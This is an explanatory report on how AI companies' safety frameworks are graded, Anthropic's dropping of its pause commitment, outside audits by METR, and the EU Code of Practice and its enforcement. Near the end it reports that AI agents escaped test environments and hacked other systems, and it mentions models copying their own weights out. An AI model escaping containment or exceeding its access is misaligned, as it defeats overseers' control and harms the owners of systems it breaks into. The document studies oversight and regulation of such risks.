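Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

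Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 51%, which means known methods could close much of the gap. Governance had the most room for this kind of copying, with a median of 20% against 75% for the best commitments combined.

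These percentages show how closely companies' written promises match an ideal drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also earn points for setting capability thresholds even if they were far too high. The study discloses a conflict of interest in one score, because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

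The study cites GovAI's rubric and builds on its account of why public grading is useful, but instead of applying the rubric, it takes its criteria from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues (2025). Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their criteria to also do well on broader ones like GovAI's, but they did not test this. GovAI's influence is clearer in the choice of criteria, many of which include practices that experts supported in GovAI's 2023 survey.

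The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers much more than safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published frameworks but each received a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

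Like GovAI's rubric, the Index uses experts and letter grades, but its bibliography does not list the rubric, and its letters follow American school grades. One of the seven experts, Robert Trager, also holds a post at GovAI, but that does not show that the rubric shaped the grading. The documented influence is from SaferAI, which developed the indicators for the frameworks domain and supplied underlying evidence. Both assessments rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

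The Index's experts were particularly concerned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making their actions depend on what competitors did.

### Measuring risk against rivals

Marginal risk is the increase in risk that a model causes over a stated baseline, such as a world in which criminals have no AI model, or the models available in 2023. It is generally easier to estimate than total risk. Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI in October 2025, consider marginal risk sensible to measure but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

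They found explicit or implicit signs of this practice in the frameworks of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI said outright that they might lower their safeguards if a rival had weaker ones, while Amazon referred only to the help a model gives beyond "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

Anthropic's reason was that if a rival had already released a dangerous model, the additional risk from its own would be small. OpenAI made much the same point. Google DeepMind wrote that some measures do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. None of the companies mentioned the commercial motive, but safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while its rivals do not may fall behind.

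The companies' argument works best for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model without safeguards may not add much risk. That holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. The argument works poorly for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It works even less well for loss of control, because if each poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one roughly doubles the risk.

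Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose every developer is willing to release a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on the market. Each release looks harmless by that standard but raises the baseline for the next. After 15 releases at that limit, the most dangerous model is about 2.1 times (1.05¹⁵) as dangerous as the original baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would reveal the increase.

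OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses the problem. It keeps OpenAI from becoming the least protective company, but OpenAI could still weaken its protections after other companies weaken theirs.

To use such a clause honestly, a company also needs to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. Companies keep much of this secret, and they struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, though it applied them anyway. Competitive pressure makes a company more likely to err in favor of using the clause.

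Williams and colleagues compare the practice to an airline asking a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has killed more passengers. They also raise the possibility of legal liability, using the example of a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine can argue that its own conduct made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Their argument is about what the clauses permit, and they give no example of an AI company that has lowered its safeguards under one.

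### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and reorganized its Responsible Scaling Policy around what competitors do. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the industry. Version 3.0 also drops the commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

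Anthropic justifies its position by arguing that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. It says that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

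In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing more information. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost.

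Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they became more positive after a closer look. They praise the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release. They also argue that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had retained the pause commitment and later relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small.

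Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A real pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a frank report will not. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or board approval before releasing very capable models. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for it.

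Under the rubric, Anthropic's change made its policy more feasible but less credible as a way to keep risk acceptable. Whether the change was worthwhile depends largely on whether the company would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, so they see little loss. The Index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change, and one of its experts wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even a small chance of a pause might have been worth keeping, particularly if other companies felt pressure to match it.

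### From documents to conduct

Under version 3.0, Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if Anthropic has redacted it heavily and the model could do something like the work of a large, top-tier research team. People who grade published documents cannot make up for this limited outside review. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says it had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful.

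The rubric's indicator for audits of implementation points to a remedy that GovAI's researchers later developed. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes their work on third-party compliance reviews, in which outsiders assess whether a company is keeping the commitments in its framework. Version 3.0 provides for an annual review of this type, but only of Anthropic's main procedural commitments. Williams and Freund do not claim that GovAI's work prompted this provision.

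*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader check, in which auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Four "AI Assurance Levels" would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification with methods meant to hold up even against deception. The paper finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

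GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes and develops the practice of embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have access to a company's systems, staff and private information comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems. METR piloted the first embedded assessment in March 2026, six months before the paper appeared.

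In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which is close to GovAI's definition. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. At OpenAI, outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends in June 2026. That left the risks of that use largely unassessed.

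The first results from Anthropic are in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That second judgment relied on access to extensive private data, and nobody could have reached it by grading the policy.

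Reviewers could not always publish the evidence they were given access to. In an earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but the public version omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said publishing that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them, but outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

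## Regulation and the EU Code of Practice, 2023 to 2026

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. GovAI's researchers had argued since 2023 that voluntary measures would not be enough and that governments would have to intervene.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons to regulate frontier AI. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed. Once many people use it, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such regulation would cover, though they did not write on their employers' behalf.

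Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models. The first is a process for setting safety standards, with input from many groups and frequent updates. The second is registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing. The third is a way to make developers comply. Voluntary certification might help, but they expected governments to need stronger tools, such as a regulator that can punish violations, or licenses for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

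They also suggested, as initial standards, that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and repeat the assessment if they later learn something important. These standards left open how detailed the law should be.

### Principles and rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *From Principles to Rules*. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, so drivers know in advance what they may do, and a camera can catch those who break it. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, which can adapt to fog and heavy traffic but requires someone to judge each case.

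Rule-based regulation requires or forbids specific behavior. It gives companies more certainty and usually costs less to enforce, but rules go out of date and companies may exploit loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principle-based regulation states broad duties and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. It suits a regulator that knows what result it wants but not how to get it, and it rewards companies for inventing better safeguards. It is also harder to enforce.

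A requirement can fall anywhere between these extremes, and one law can contain both kinds. Lawmakers can also leave the detail to others. Schuett and colleagues distinguish three levels: legislation, agency regulation, and voluntary standards written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level is more specific than the one above it, so a vague duty in a statute can become a strict rule at a lower level.

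Two sets of questions help to place a requirement. One set determines how specific it should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

The other set determines who should write the detail:

- Who has the expertise and information?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how slow is that process?
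- Whose incentives match the aim?
- Can the body that delegates the work oversee the one that does it?

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices that the British government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. The list covered safety frameworks, model evaluations, reporting, security, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on AI risks, prevention of misuse, and checks on training data. They call their method coarse and say they are quite unsure exactly where many of the requirements belong.

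They would keep the duty to have a safety framework abstract at all three levels because the risks are poorly understood, capability thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities. Companies also hold most of the expertise, and legislatures and standards bodies may be too slow to keep up. The law might therefore require a framework and describe its purpose and main parts, in at least as much detail as the commitments companies made in Seoul. It would not set the thresholds or say when to run which test.

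Schuett and colleagues treat reporting differently and want quite specific rules for it. Governments already know roughly what information they need, many companies already publish model cards, and regulators routinely collect information. Companies also have reasons to withhold it.

That last reason applies at least as strongly to safety frameworks, since a company loses far more from a pause than from a disclosure. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to address the problem, so their case for abstract duties depends on the quality of that oversight.

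### Seven assumptions, two years later

They make three recommendations. Policymakers should first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers do so, which might mean requiring a safety case before each release or even stationing regulators permanently in developers' offices. Governments should also urgently build their own expertise. As they learn more, the approach should probably become more rule-based.

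Two of the seven assumptions behind the recommendations still look right in 2026. One is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, as Anthropic's difficulty in choosing evaluations for its thresholds suggests. The other is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and the leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause. Schuett and colleagues admit that this second assumption could support either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also try to game a rule.

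Two more of Schuett and colleagues' assumptions now need qualification. Many safety practices were new in 2024, and safeguards for the most capable models remain unproven, but companies have since gained experience in writing frameworks, reporting test results and hosting outside assessors. Outsiders can also contribute a lot when companies give them access. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks and piloted embedded assessment, although Schuett and colleagues thought developers were best placed to invent safety practices because they have the researchers, the money and unrestricted access to their models.

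The remaining three assumptions are about what regulators and companies can handle. The first, that regulators have limited expertise and information, was true in 2024. Regulators can use new legal powers to get information, but they still need people who understand it. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that regulators would find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. This may be true, but judging is still hard. METR needed extensive private data to judge a single threshold at Anthropic. Finally, Schuett and colleagues assumed that developers could handle legal uncertainty because they were few and rich, which fits Google better than Cohere, a much smaller company.

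The argument for firmer rules is that a company that interprets its own duty can reinterpret it when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause because it had written the commitment itself. A legal rule requiring a pause after a certain test result would have removed that choice, although a rule based on a badly chosen test could stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Other rules could limit training compute, prohibit particular capabilities or specify which training methods developers may use.

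Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be preferable if adequate safeguards exist and policymakers can put them into rules, if others can innovate on safety about as well as developers can, and if legal certainty is a key aim. They did not think these conditions were met in 2024. By 2026, the case for rules on outside assessment and disclosure was stronger, but there was still no agreed basis for writing capability thresholds into law.

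In their main historical example, American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting toward principles from the 1990s. By then the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less knowledge, which is a reason to begin with principles but does not guarantee that good rules will follow.

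### From the AI Act to the Code

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. As CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail.

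In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) said that providers could rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Once European standards bodies produce a suitable harmonized standard, following it should create a legal presumption that the provider complies. The Code gives less protection, since following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In GovAI's scheme, the Code partly serves as a voluntary standard until a formal one exists.

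The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which dealt with providers' internal risk management and governance, according to the Commission's announcement of September 30, 2024 (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024). Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group, and Anka Reuel of Stanford was the other vice-chair.

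The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows how the work was divided. The governance part included risk ownership, independent assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Working Group 2 handled risk assessment, including risk analysis. Working Group 3, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handled technical mitigation, including safety reports and decisions about whether to deploy a model. Anderljung's position is therefore better evidence of influence on governance than on thresholds or safety cases.

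Many other people shaped the text. Nearly 1,000 took part in the opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission reported receiving 354 written submissions on the first draft. CEPIC, a picture-industry association, relayed AI Office figures showing more than 1,600 submissions across three drafts.

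### GovAI's papers and the final text

The final version of the chapter appeared on July 10, 2025, as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its ten commitments mention a report by the research organization RAND on securing model weights, but no GovAI paper. An argument that GovAI influenced the commitments would therefore have to rely on Anderljung's participation and on similarities between the commitments and GovAI's work.

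The resemblance is closest in how Measure 8.1 divides responsibility among four roles. A board committee oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks their work creates and assign responsibilities to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate.

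These roles correspond to Schuett's three lines of defense and the board above them, though the measure does not use that name. Anderljung helped lead the group on governance, which is further evidence of a connection. But banks used the three lines before Schuett applied them to AI, and the Code's phrase "management body in its supervisory function" is standard in EU banking law, so the drafters could have taken the whole arrangement from finance. They also asked for less than Schuett did. A company that adopts these roles can presume that it has fulfilled the measure, but it may choose another arrangement, and even the recommended one allows an "equivalent" to internal audit.

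On acceptable risk, Samwald and colleagues require companies to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates. Companies must leave a safety margin and explain why their tiers keep risk acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use a label such as "moderate". Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to support them. Anderljung was an author of that paper, but the evidence that it influenced the Code is mostly this resemblance. Companies' own frameworks and the Seoul commitments already used thresholds, and the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity.

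Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators, ideally, to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Code leaves that decision to companies. Under the Code, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, so a signatory that drops a pause commitment from its own framework still has one under the Code. How much that commitment restrains the company depends on the criteria it has written for acceptable risk.

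The Code also contains some of the reasoning about competitors that GovAI later criticized. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is one of the better uses of such reasoning, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But "capabilities" is a broad term, and a model that is less capable overall might still be better at one dangerous task.

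Before releasing a model, a company must also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. The report must include the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report every six months.

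This has much in common with the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues proposed, including the stated limits on when the argument holds. However, the Code does not require companies to break their justification into smaller claims or to have anyone write the opposing case. The AI Office also does not have to approve the report before release. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version. The evidence for GovAI's influence is again resemblance. Other likely sources include companies' system cards, other researchers' proposals for AI safety cases, and the practice of older industries.

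The mix of broad and detailed requirements also fits *From Principles to Rules*. Safeguards must be "appropriate" and evaluations "state-of-the-art", and companies need not follow the examples listed for each. The incident-reporting rules are much more exact. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

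The plan in the first draft was for each measure to have specific sub-measures and performance indicators. The final chapter has neither. This change brought the Code closer to GovAI's position, but here too the only evidence of GovAI's influence is the resemblance. The change may have had other causes, since the AI Act's duties are themselves broad, the drafters were short of time, and companies were pressing for lighter obligations.

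The Code has begun to influence safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

### Objections and signatures

The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies criticized the EU's digital rules as too burdensome and asked for a delay in enforcing the Act, which the Commission refused at the time. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

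The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Code is voluntary and that the chapter offers one way to meet duties that apply only to providers of the most advanced models. Smaller companies can also use simplified procedures. Meta's complaint still has some basis, since the Act does not mention risk committees or chief risk officers. But the Code presents these as one way to comply, and a company that refuses to sign must show by other means that it meets the same broad duties.

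Two civil society groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had the opposite worry, complaining in 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. The Commission said that providers had separate workshops because they were the Code's main addressees. By the third draft, the chairs also planned to invite civil society organizations to further discussions, according to the European Commission (2025). Providers needed to explain what was feasible, but they also had the most to gain from weaker measures. The published drafts do not show which changes came from their workshops.

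The final text also gives the public less information than it gives the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. People outside government who want to grade companies will therefore still depend largely on what the companies choose to release.

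By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit but failed to produce one. By signing the Code, it made that promise again, this time under a law with penalties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models, and order a company to recall a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU now has a supervisor with enforcement powers, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but it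 did not adopt licensing, their other option.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

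The Code appears to cover such events. Its commitments apply during development as well as after release, and its list of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and models copying their own weights out of a company's systems. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to penalize a company for what its models do before release, even if the company has signed the Code.
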